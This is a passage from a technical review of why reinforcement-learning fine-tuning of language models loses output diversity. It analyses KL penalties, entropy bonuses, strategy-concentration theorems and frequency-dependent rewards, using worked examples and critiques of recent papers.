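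The trend also contradicts the theory. Under the paper's bounds, over-sharpening increases with the ratio of self-similarity to cross-similarity. But Siamese accuracy fell fastest when the two breeds' features were most similar, and the appendix lists the *lowest* ratio for that case, 1.38 compared with 1.72 when they were least similar. The main text says the ratio rises with similarity, but in the appendix it falls.

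### Strategies and the concentration theorem

Huang and colleagues use the kernel K to define a *strategy* without reference to the meaning of the text. Two responses are neighbours if K between them is positive and their values of K with each examined response differ by at most a fraction ε of the largest absolute value of K among the examined responses. A strategy is a set of responses with exactly the same neighbours.

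This definition always produces a valid partition, but it can put very similar responses into different strategies. If response 1 neighbours 2, and 2 neighbours 3, but 1 and 3 differ slightly too much to be neighbours, then all three have different sets of neighbours and each forms its own strategy. The partition also depends on ε, the model's current parameters and which responses the researcher examines.

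Huang and colleagues compared the definition with ordinary solution methods. They collected correct MATH-500 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used another language model to label the method in each. Pairs of solutions that used the same method had much more positive coupling than pairs that used different methods, whose coupling was weak or negative. Methods therefore seem to be a reasonable proxy for these strategies, at least on this model and benchmark.

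Their Theorem 1 states that training concentrates nearly all of a problem's probability on a single strategy. It covers GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses, under the following conditions:

- The training and test problems are large independent samples from the same source.
- Training uses gradient descent and draws fresh responses from the latest policy at every step.
- Test accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1 for the first 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate.
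- The learning rate is far below the clipping limit, and the response length L satisfies 1 ≪ L ≪ 1/η ≪ L³.

With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the strategies defined at the start holds at least 1 − ζ of the probability mass from the end of a burn-in much shorter than L steps until step 1/η. The tolerances ζ and δ can be small, but must be large enough relative to η.

In the proof, a strategy's growth depends on its coupling with rewarded and punished responses throughout the training set, so two methods that earn the same reward on one problem can grow at different rates. If method A uses brute-force calculation and method B a special trick, updates from hundreds of other problems may raise A's probability and barely change B's. Huang and colleagues describe this as a preference for correct, widely useful methods over correct methods that apply only in a narrow field. The theorem is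 probably most useful for showing that this mechanism, unlike drift, can break ties in the reward even with exact gradients.

### How restrictive the conditions are

Fan and colleagues use a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With responses of 1,000 tokens, the three scales are a thousand, a million and a billion, which fits the length condition numerically. With responses of 100 tokens, L³ is only a million and the condition fails. Even a numerical fit doesn't establish that the condition holds, because the theorem is about plain gradient descent. Most language-model training, including that of Fan and colleagues, uses optimisers such as AdamW that rescale each parameter's gradient, so a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ has a different effect.

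The proof also requires gradients whose size grows in proportion to response length L. One lemma gives a lower bound of m times L, but it defines m as the smallest value of gradient size divided by length during the training window, so m is positive but may still depend on L. For responses sampled from the model itself, the gradients of successive tokens are uncorrelated, so the typical size of their sum grows more like √L. The theorem's time scales therefore need more justification than this lemma provides.

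A further step is that different strategies almost surely have different growth rates. This sets no minimum on the difference, just as the absence of exact ties in a learned reward sets none. The time needed is inversely proportional to the difference, so a tiny difference could require far longer than the promised burn-in.

The theorem's conclusion is also surprisingly strong. It is stated for every small ε, and a small enough ε can make each response its own strategy. A single exact text would then take nearly all the probability in fewer steps than the text has tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the entropies that others report late in training. If the final 0.08 of Fan and colleagues' DAPO run is in nats per token, it amounts to 80 nats over 1,000 tokens, far too much for the model to be repeating one text nearly every time. Concentration on broad methods is much more plausible than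 concentration on one text, but the theorem doesn't distinguish them.

### Accuracy crashes and lost strategies

To explain a sudden drop in accuracy late in training, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, and compared GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and two versions of GRPO that penalise moving away from the starting model. On problems from the 2026 AIME, accuracy improved at first under all five training methods but eventually collapsed. Results from prompts that asked for particular methods indicated that distinct strategies had become harder to elicit.

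Their explanation adds a second theorem, a lower bound on the total number of usable strategies across N test problems. The bound is of order m·N^(P − γ), where P is accuracy, m is the smallest number of strategies that any problem starts with, and γ limits how often a response to one problem gives the right answer to another. They argue that accuracy must eventually crash because training reduces the number of strategies, while high accuracy requires many.

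The conflict is less sharp than they suggest. A model that keeps only one correct method for each problem has lost all its alternatives but still answers every problem correctly. The bound also allows high accuracy with a single strategy per problem. With 500 problems, m = 4, γ close to zero and the bound's unspecified constant set to 1, 500 surviving strategies are enough for an accuracy of about 78%. Theorem 1 assumes only that accuracy is between 0 and 1, and this assumption still holds if accuracy falls to 5%.

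Huang and colleagues acknowledge that concentration need not cause a crash on GPQA, a science benchmark with four answer choices, because a response to one question easily matches the right answer to another. MATH-500 is also a doubtful case because many of its problems have the same small whole numbers as answers.

Other experiments also separate the two events. In the 11 training runs of Cui and colleagues described earlier, token entropy fell almost to zero while accuracy levelled off without crashing. The low entropy doesn't prove that only one method survived, but the runs show that a policy can become very concentrated and keep its accuracy. Lost strategies could also be a symptom of a crash, because a model that starts to produce broken text will lose accuracy and fail to follow requests for particular methods.

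The proposed warning signal, the *Mirrored Entanglement Index*, has a similar limitation. It measures how closely the logit gradients of a group's responses line up. It is 1 when the gradients are unrelated on average and equals the group size when they are identical. The alarm threshold, 1.013, comes from normal variation in two Qwen models before reinforcement learning. In a GRPO run, the index passed the threshold early and surged before accuracy fell. It could therefore be a useful alarm, but a rise doesn't prove that lost strategies are the cause, because gradients may also line up when responses become repetitive or broken.

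### Mesh Learning

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy, *Mesh Learning*, which trains the model on several methods for each problem and keeps any of them from getting far ahead of the others. Before training, another language model writes four short prefixes for every problem, each naming a different method without doing any of the calculation. The policy then generates a separate group of responses for each prefix. At test time, the policy gets no prefix and must propose a method itself.

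The second component is a penalty on unequal growth. For each method, it measures how much the average log-probability of the correct responses has risen relative to the starting model. A softmax turns these increases into shares, and the penalty is lowest, at zero, when all four shares are equal. It pushes down methods that have grown faster than average and pushes up the others. Comparing with the starting model avoids a bias against methods that need longer solutions.

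| Model and benchmark | Best of the five standard methods (%) | Mesh Learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2026 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 84.3 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2026 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 71.8 | 73.4 |

Mesh Learning scored highest on all four benchmarks for both Qwen models. For Phi-4-mini-reasoning, where the comparison included only GRPO and DAPO, it gained 3.3 to 11.5 points. The largest gain on Qwen, 13.4 points on AIME 2026, looks less precise as a count of responses. The competition has 30 problems and each score averages four attempts, so the gain is about 16 more correct responses out of 120.

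Mesh Learning's advantage remained with a larger sampling budget. With 128 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 32.6 percentage points more of the 2026 AIME than the baselines did. This suggests that Mesh Learning preserved or added ways of solving problems that the other training runs lacked, though the result doesn't measure how many.

Adding only the prefixes to the standard methods brought little or no improvement, so better hints alone don't explain the result. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to balancing the methods during training. Their main comparison has no run with the balancing penalty but without the prefixes, so it doesn't show how much the penalty would help without the enforced variety of methods.

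## What KL penalties and entropy bonuses prevent

The usual defence against these losses is to penalise the policy for moving away from the model as it was before reward training, the *reference policy*. If the reference gives outcome i probability qᵢ, the penalised objective is

J(p) = Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The second sum is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, written KL(p‖q), and β is a positive weight.

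### The tilted reference

Multiply each reference probability by exp(rᵢ/β) and rescale the results to sum to 1:

p*ᵢ = qᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z, where Z = Σ qₖ exp(rₖ/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives rᵢ = β(log p*ᵢ − log qᵢ + log Z). When we substitute this into the objective, the terms in log qᵢ cancel and leave

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so p* is the unique optimum. Dymetman gives this proof. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity and calls p* the exponential tilt of the reference.

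The best policy under the KL penalty, p*, is the one that unpenalised replicator dynamics would reach at t = 1/β if they started from the reference policy. When β = 0.1, for example, t = 10. The penalty therefore has the same effect on the final policy as stopping the replicator dynamics early.

In the next table, the starting policy of the four-outcome example is the reference.

| β | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
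|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.76 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.120 | 0.433 | 0.088 | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.548 | 0.183 | 0.269 | 0.00002 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.00005 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.999995 | 0.56 |

The odds of getting A or B rather than C are 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. The odds of A against B are 3 to 1 in every row.

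### A theorem about zero

An exponential is never zero, so if rewards are finite and β is positive, the optimum gives positive probability to every outcome that the reference allows. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, state this as a theorem for a game in which one language model writes faulty reasoning steps and another tries to spot them. With the opponent held fixed, each outcome has a fixed expected payoff, so each player's best response is a tilted reference with full support. They conclude that the writer "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

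This theorem rules out exact face collapse at the optimum. Softmax policies already have full support at every finite step, so the theorem adds only that the limit of training is also in the interior of the simplex, if training finds the optimum. An outcome with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, because giving it any probability would make the penalty infinite.

The theorem provides little protection against effective collapse. Since Z is at most exp(r*/β), where r* is the highest reward, an outcome's optimal probability is at least

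qᵢ exp(−(r* − rᵢ)/β).

For D, this lower bound is 0.00001 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001 it is about 10⁻⁴³⁵, too small for standard 64-bit arithmetic to distinguish from zero. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest payoffs as the penalty weight goes to zero. "Low-support" in their conclusion can therefore only refer to exact zeros. They also say they do not claim to find the game's equilibrium in practice.

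### Near-ties and exact ties

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw out the consequences for diversity in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper. In the ratio of two optimal probabilities Z cancels, so

log(p*ᵢ/p*ⱼ) = log(qᵢ/qⱼ) + (rᵢ − rⱼ)/β.

With β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 between two outputs multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by about 10⁴³. If a learned reward model scored one good poem 0.1 higher than another, it would in effect remove the second poem from the optimal policy, even if the gap were only noise.

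Two outcomes are equally likely at the optimum when the two terms on the right cancel. B's reward is 0.1 higher than C's, but C is four times as likely under the reference, so the two are equally likely at β = 0.1/log 4, or about 0.072. Lowering β below that value makes B more likely than C. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a similar prediction in a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1. They calculated that the more likely outcome would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

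If two outcomes have the same reward, the second term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference, whatever the value of β. An unusual correct answer therefore remains less likely than a familiar one. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to explore rare lines of reasoning, makes the same point and describes the result as "systematically neglecting" rare but valid answers.

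GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward outcomes have high probability. By that definition, if the reference prefers one correct answer by 15 to 1, the optimum counts as collapsed, even though it inherits that imbalance from the reference and has exactly the same variety among correct answers. With right-or-wrong rewards, every correct answer also gains probability, as in Fan and colleagues' infinite-sample formula.

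The optimum therefore can't explain the more worrying result in some language-model experiments, where pass@k for large k falls below the starting model's. For a given problem, pass@k depends only on the total probability of correct answers, and tilting by a right-or-wrong reward always raises that total. A fall on a training problem must have another cause, such as sampling noise, the limits of the model family or an optimiser that hasn't found the optimum.

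GX-Chen and colleagues' own language-model test also seems to involve more than the objective. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally, with β between 0.001 and 0.03 and several random seeds. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer. Most of these chose 1, which the starting model preferred. An optimum that preserves the starting ratio can't favour 2 in some runs and 1 in others. Drift from finite batches can, and it could also turn a moderate initial preference into near certainty. (Their remedy, MARA, changes the rewards so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum.)

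### Changing the direction of the penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(p‖q), the penalty used so far, is called *reverse KL* and averages over what the policy produces. *Forward KL*, KL(q‖p), averages over what the reference produces, so it heavily penalises a policy that has nearly stopped producing something the reference often does. A forward penalty might therefore preserve more diversity.

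For average reward minus β times the forward KL, setting the derivatives equal gives a different optimum:

pᵢ = βqᵢ/(Λ − rᵢ).

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. Two outcomes with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio, so a forward penalty also doesn't make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that this objective is not equivalent to minimising a forward KL from any fixed target distribution, so the usual intuitions about forward KL may not apply.

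The abstract of the 2026 version by GX-Chen and colleagues makes the stronger claim that both penalties tend to concentrate the optimum on a single high-reward region under common settings. For near-ties, however, the two penalties differ greatly. The following comparison is an original calculation.

| β | C, reverse penalty | C, forward penalty | D, reverse penalty | D, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
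| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.00002 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.038 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.004 | about 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 0.0002 |

With the forward penalty, a suppressed outcome's probability falls roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially in 1/β. C still appears in a few hundred samples even at β = 0.001. However, the worthless outcome D also appears more often.

That drawback may matter in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two directions on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, and finds that reverse KL works better, probably because forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for maths. The result also depended on how the algorithm estimated the divergence from samples, especially for forward KL, so one comparison on one model doesn't settle which direction is better.

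### Is reverse KL mode-seeking?

A common explanation for collapse is that reverse KL is "mode-seeking". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the standard account. Reverse KL penalises a model only where the model puts probability, so the model can settle on one peak of a target distribution and ignore the others. Forward KL penalises it for missing any part of the target, which makes the model spread out. (The textbook also uses the mode-seeking property to explain why reinforcement learning can forget *less* than supervised training, since the policy can shift one peak towards the target without disturbing another.)

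In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of diversity under GRPO to reverse KL minimisation. They start from an objective of average reward plus α times entropy. Maximising it is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to a target distribution proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward. GRPO has no entropy bonus, so they let α go to zero and conclude that the target becomes a single highest-reward response. In their view, the usual KL penalty towards a reference policy doesn't prevent the policy from collapsing within the high-reward region.

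As α approaches 0, the target distribution, proportional to exp(r/α), collapses to a single response only if one response has the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, it approaches an even split among them, such as 50% each for A and B. If the target were a single response, matching it by forward KL would produce the same collapse, so the direction of the divergence would not be the cause.

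Adding the KL penalty also changes the target to the tilted reference. A policy that can represent this distribution minimises the reverse KL by matching it, including all its peaks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* constructs an example with a reward that makes the optimum an exact mixture of two bell curves. The reward is artificial because it depends on how far the reference under- or overweights each output, but the example shows that reverse KL doesn't always select one peak.

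The mode-seeking argument applies only when the policy can't match its target. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this by fitting two families of distributions to a target with two peaks. A single bell curve settled on one peak under reverse KL and spread across both under forward KL. When the model could adjust every probability separately, it recovered both peaks under either KL.

Li and colleagues report that their method, DMPO, scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality for hard optimisation problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. But these results don't test whether the direction of KL matters, because DMPO adds a squared-error term to GRPO instead of a forward KL. They justify this term as an approximation to KL when the two distributions are close, but in that case forward and reverse KL are nearly equal.

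DMPO also compares responses by average log-probability per token, which undermines the claim that a perfect match would make the policy sample in proportion to exp(r/α). If the target odds of two 1,000-token responses are 2 to 1, matching the per-token averages exactly makes the policy's odds of sampling them 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1.

### When the model cannot represent the target

A model family is *misspecified* if it doesn't contain the target distribution. A simple example is the earlier model that chooses two symbols independently, where 00 and 11 are the correct answers. Suppose the reference gives each string probability 0.25. The tilted target then always gives 00 and 11 equal probability, but this original calculation shows that the best policy the model can represent behaves very differently.

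| β | Target: 11 and 00 | Best representable policy: 11 and 00 | Accuracy of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.42 and 0.42 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.46 and 0.46 | 0.73 and 0.02 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.497 and 0.497 | 0.986 and 0.00005 | 98.6% |

Above β = 0.5, the penalty outweighs any gain in accuracy and the model stays at the reference. Below 0.5, the model has to favour either 00 or 11, which are equally good by symmetry. This collapse is the global optimum within this family, so a better optimiser or larger batches would not prevent it. Fitting the model to an even split of 00 and 11 with forward KL would keep both answers, but half of its outputs would be wrong.

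Dymetman makes the general argument for right-or-wrong rewards. He proves that as β goes to zero, the tilted reference approaches what he calls the *filtered model*, which is the reference restricted to correct outputs and rescaled. He also shows that the filtered model beats any other fixed policy once β is small enough, with a threshold that depends on the other policy. The tilted reference always scores higher than the filtered model, but it is not a fixed policy because it changes with β.

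For two policies p and p′ with accuracies μ and μ′, he also proves that

J(p′) − J(p) = (μ′ − μ) − β[KL(p′‖q) − KL(p‖q)].

As the KL coefficient β shrinks, any fixed advantage in accuracy eventually outweighs closeness to the reference policy. A highly accurate policy that gives only one answer can then score higher than a less accurate policy that gives many.

Dymetman argues, but does not prove, that a language model can easily memorise one correct text but may be unable to spread probability correctly over all correct texts, so the most accurate policies it can represent tend to be nearly deterministic. He calls the resulting collapse "a qualitative prediction". But the same identity implies that, of two equally accurate policies, the objective favours the one closer to the reference, so a small β favours a nearly deterministic policy only if more varied policies are less accurate.

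His numerical example is the three-token model described earlier. A string is correct if its last token matches its first, but the model's last token depends only on the middle one. With the symbols 0, 1 and 2, nine of the 27 strings are correct, and the filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At β = 0.2, the trained policy had 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it had 97% on 000 alone.

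Misspecification explains only the first part of this loss. A model of this kind that is always correct can use at most three strings, because each middle token determines the last token and therefore the first. But it can represent the reference restricted to 000, 111 and 222. That policy is also fully accurate and is closer to the reference than a policy that only produces 000, so it scores higher at every positive β. The loss of 111 and 222 must therefore have happened because gradient ascent failed to find the best policy in the family.

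Dymetman found this kind of failure when he removed the restriction on the last token. The model could then represent the filtered distribution, but gradient ascent from the reference still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests that lowering β gradually would help.

Dymetman compares the collapsed policy with the one that best matches the filtered model by forward KL, as evidence that the restricted family can do better. That second policy is much more varied, but only about 39% of its outputs are correct, little more than the reference's 35%. It is unclear how severe this trade-off is for a large language model, because nobody can list all its possible outputs and compute the best representable policy, as he did for 27 strings.

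### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference. Juneja and colleagues write the connection as

−KL(p‖q) = H(p) + Σ pᵢ log qᵢ.

A KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a bonus for outcomes that are likely under the reference. If the reference is uniform, the second bonus is constant and the penalty acts only as an entropy bonus. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the optimal probability of outcome i is proportional to exp(rᵢ/α), where rᵢ is its reward.

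The optimal policy under an entropy bonus makes A and B equally likely, which a KL penalty cannot do at any value of β when the reference prefers A. The entropy bonus handles near-ties no better than the KL penalty does, because a reward gap of 0.1 still multiplies the odds of the higher-reward option by exp(0.1/α).

The drawback of a uniform reference is that it contains no information about which outcomes are sensible. Suppose one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the possible texts is a correct answer, with a reward of 1 for correct texts and 0 for the rest. The total probability of the correct texts must grow by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰ to reach one half, so α must be about 1/log(10¹⁰⁰), or 0.0043. At α = 0.005, only about one sample in 10¹³ is correct, while at α = 0.004, all but about three in a billion are correct. A language-model reference already gives nearly all nonsense negligible probability. If 10%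 of its answers are correct, a KL penalty with β = 0.23 gives an optimum with 90% accuracy, as Dymetman calculates.

The two terms can also be combined, as in Juneja and colleagues' game. With a KL penalty of weight β and an entropy bonus of weight α, the optimum is proportional to

qᵢ^(β/(α+β)) exp(rᵢ/(α + β)).

The exponent on qᵢ is below 1, which flattens the reference. With both weights at 0.05 in the four-outcome example, the odds of A against B fall from 3 to 1 to 1.7 to 1, and D's probability is still only about 0.002%. The entropy bonus thus reduces the reference's preference among tied answers, while the KL penalty continues to discourage nonsense. (In language-model training, the bonus usually applies to next-token entropy instead.)

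### Whether a penalty prevents collapse

Sinha and colleagues write that KL regularisation "merely opposes" the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning, but Juneja and colleagues write in an appendix heading that regularisation prevents collapse. Both can be right, because they are about different kinds of diversity loss. At the optimum over all distributions, a positive β prevents exact zeros and keeps tied outcomes at their reference ratio without any tuning. Tuning matters for outcomes with slightly lower rewards, and for models that can't represent the optimum.

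It also matters because training may stop long before it reaches the optimum. At the start, the policy equals the reference and the penalty has no gradient, so a softmax policy begins by favouring A over B just as it would without a penalty. Once C and D are negligible, the log-odds s of A against B return to their reference value s₀ at the rate

ds/dt = −2β p_A p_B (s − s₀).

If A has reached 94% and B has fallen to 6%, the time scale for this correction is about 90 units at β = 0.1 but about 9,000 at β = 0.001. The rarer B has become, the longer the recovery takes. A run with a small β can therefore end with far less variety than the policy that maximises its objective, even with exact gradients. Finite batches make recovery even harder because the policy rarely samples B.

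GRPO weakens the KL penalty further as the model becomes more accurate. It divides the advantage by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, which affects the direction of the update in the same way as multiplying the penalty coefficient β by σ. At 99% accuracy σ is about 0.1, so a nominal β of 0.001 acts like 0.0001.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested how well a fixed penalty works late in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked, then continued training from that checkpoint, using it as the penalty's reference model. Without a penalty, accuracy soon declined even though the training reward kept rising. Penalty weights (β) from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the decline. At β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly. In Huang, Xu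 and Li's experiments with other models, described earlier, accuracy also eventually collapsed under both versions of GRPO that penalised distance from the starting model.

These experiments show that a fixed penalty doesn't reliably preserve accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about diversity. Huang, Wu and colleagues found that as they increased β, reverse KL fell but forward KL from the reference stayed high, and they infer that the policy had dropped some of the reference's solutions. But forward KL also rises when a policy stops making the reference's mistakes. If the reference is right half the time and β = 0.1, the exact tilted optimum has a reverse KL of 0.69 nats and a forward KL of 4.3, yet it keeps the correct answers in their original proportions to one another. To show that solutions have disappeared, an experiment would have to measure the variety of correct answers separately.

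## When the reward changes with the policy

Except for scores that a training method computes from the policy itself, every reward discussed so far has been fixed, so an outcome earned the same reward however often the policy produced it. In many closed loops, the reward isn't fixed. An animal's success depends on what its rivals do, a listener may tire of a song, and a reward model changes when its developers retrain it. With such a reward, a system can score every outcome with one number, shift probability towards the high scores, and still end with more entropy than it started with.

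### Fisher's theorem

In biology, where the replicator equation originated, rᵢ is the *fitness*, or growth rate, of type i. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher stated what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, that fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives a short proof of a precise version. By the product rule, the average fitness r̄ changes at the rate

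dr̄/dt = Σ (dpᵢ/dt) rᵢ + Σ pᵢ (drᵢ/dt).

Substituting the replicator equation turns the first sum into Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)rᵢ, which is the variance of fitness. The second sum is zero if every type's fitness is constant.

In the four-outcome example, the variance starts at 0.146, so the average reward, initially 0.76, starts rising at that rate. By t = 10 the variance has fallen to 0.002. The lecture notes *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) state that selection ends when the variance in fitness reaches zero. The population can still be mixed at that point. For example, a population of 75% A and 25% B has no variance in fitness, because A and B are equally fit, but it has an entropy of 0.56 nats.

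The variance can also rise before it falls. Under constant fitness it changes at the rate Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)³, which is positive when a few types are much fitter than the rest. If a type with fitness 1 starts at 1% among rivals with fitness 0, the variance grows from 0.01 to 0.25 and then shrinks.

Fisher's result also requires an infinitely large population without mutation, according to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*. For a population that reproduces in separate generations, *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) gives the gain per generation as the variance divided by the mean. In the example, multiplying each probability by its reward therefore raises the average reward by 0.146/0.76, from 0.76 to 0.95, in one round.

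### Hawks and doves

If fitness depends on the mix of types, the second sum in Baez's equation is usually not zero, and it can outweigh the first. The standard example is a contest between two animals over something worth 2. A hawk fights for it and a dove gives way. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets 0, while two doves share it and get 1 each. When two hawks fight, the winner gets 2 and the loser suffers an injury that counts as −4, so each hawk averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

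Let x be the share of hawks, and suppose that animals meet at random. A hawk then averages 2 − 3x and a dove 1 − x, so hawks do better when they make up less than half the population and worse when they make up more. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x),

and the population settles at half hawks and half doves from any mixed start.

| Time t | Share of hawks | Average payoff | Entropy (nats) |
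|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Probability always moves towards the type with the higher score, yet entropy rises and the average payoff halves. When 10% of the animals are hawks, the variance in payoff contributes 0.058 to the rate of change of the average payoff, and the fall in both types' payoffs contributes −0.086. The average payoff is 1 − 2x², where x is the share of hawks, so it is highest when all the animals are doves. But an all-dove population can't last once a single hawk appears, because the hawk earns 2 while the doves around it earn about 1.

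The mixture does not depend on using the replicator equation. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Settings* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani et al., 2022) proves that, for one population playing against itself, the softmax gradient and the replicator equation have the same stable states in the interior of the simplex. The extra factor pᵢ, which made the softmax gradient lose B in the fixed-reward example, therefore does not destroy a mixture that the rewards keep stable.

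If each of two outcomes earns a reward equal to its own share, as when people prefer whatever is already popular, the even split is unstable, because the equation is the same as for hawks and doves but with the opposite sign. An outcome that starts at 51% reaches 99% by t = 11, whereas it would stay at 51% under fixed equal rewards. The STaR score described earlier has this effect among correct answers, because it gives each correct response its share of all correct responses.

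Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of two outcomes change at a rate equal to the difference in their current rewards. A reward that favours the more common outcome speeds up concentration, because that outcome's advantage grows with its share. If the reward favours the rarer outcome instead, both can persist, provided the effect is strong enough to cancel any fixed advantage. For example, suppose A and C have rewards of 1 and 0.9, each minus 0.2 times the outcome's own share. Their shares settle at 75% and 25%. If the deduction is only 0.05 times the share, A has the higher reward even when it makes up the whole population, so C disappears.

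The hawk-dove mixture is stable because hawks meet other hawks from their own population. If two separate policies instead learn by playing each other, a policy's hawks do worse only when the other policy produces more hawks, not when it produces more itself. The policy that starts with more hawks ends with only hawks, and its opponent ends with only doves. Bernasconi and colleagues prove more generally that, under the softmax gradient with two learning populations, no mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and the policies either keep returning near their earlier states or approach the border of the simplex.

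### Rock-paper-scissors and cyclic preferences

Under some rewards, rare strategies have an advantage but the population never settles. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, paper spreads when most of the population plays rock, scissors spread once paper is common, and rock spreads again once scissors are common. Under the replicator equation, the relative growth rates of the three strategies add up to zero, so the product of their shares stays constant and none can vanish.

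A population that starts with 90% rock and 5% each of paper and scissors cycles indefinitely. Each type in turn rises to 90% and falls to about 0.9%, while entropy varies between 0.39 and 0.74 nats. Over time, the average share of each type approaches one third. Hennes and colleagues use this property of the replicator equation in zero-sum games as a starting point for their algorithm. A snapshot of such a system can look collapsed even though no type has been permanently lost. With finite samples, a type might be lost, since a batch of 16 misses a type with a 0.9% share about 86% of the time.

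The payoffs determine whether the cycle lasts. If a win raises the payoff more than a loss lowers it, the population spirals in to equal shares. If a loss lowers it more, the swings grow and the population passes ever closer to each vertex in turn. Bernasconi and colleagues' simulations of two populations learning by the softmax gradient suggest chaos, with trajectories that start close together ending far apart.

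Human preferences can form the same kind of cycle if people judge answer 1 against 2 by accuracy, 2 against 3 by brevity, and 3 against 1 by tone. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study repeated preference training in which a response's reward is its win rate against a mixture of samples. A fraction λ of those samples comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. With the symbols changed slightly, their update is

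pᵢ′ ∝ pᵢ^α qᵢ^(1−α) exp(b wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the win rate, b the strength of the update, q a fixed reference policy and α the degree to which the reference follows the current policy.

For rock-paper-scissors preferences, where each response beats the next with probability ½ + a, they show that the even split is unstable when

α² + a²b²λ²/3 > 1.

If the reference always equals the current policy (α = 1), any use of the policy's own samples is enough to cause oscillation. With α = 0.9, a = 0.3 and all samples from the current policy, oscillation begins when b exceeds about 2.5.

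If preferences instead follow a consistent ranking, changing the policy still changes the win rates but not their order, because the best response has the highest win rate against any mixture. Chen and colleagues prove that if the ranking is suitably strict and α = 1, the policy converges to the top response, and after some point entropy falls at every step. Frequency dependence therefore preserves variety only if it can reverse the order of the rewards.

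With α below 1, the policy stays off the vertex but can come very close to it. Setting pᵢ′ = pᵢ in the update gives a policy proportional to qᵢ exp(b wᵢ/(1 − α)), which is the tilted reference from the previous section with a penalty weight of (1 − α)/b. The reference therefore keeps its full influence on the odds between responses. With α = 0.9 and b = 1, a win-rate gap of 0.1 multiplies those odds by only 2.7. Chen and colleagues' argument that a more diverse reference can't fundamentally prevent the policy from coming so close to the vertex, because repeated rounds dilute the reference's influence, is too strong.

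They also ran the update for 3,000 rounds on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of language-model responses. Each table compared four responses to one prompt; 118 tables were cyclic and 4,924 had a consistent ranking. On average, raising α or the product bλ increased oscillation in the cyclic tables and drove entropy towards zero in the others. They did not train a language model. Each comparison used a randomly chosen attribute, and switching between attributes could itself create a cycle, so the experiment doesn't show how often human preferences are cyclic in practice.

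### Mutation

Mutation keeps poor types in a population by continually producing new ones. Suppose that individuals mutate at rate μ and the mutants' types follow a fixed distribution q. Then

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) + μ(qᵢ − pᵢ).

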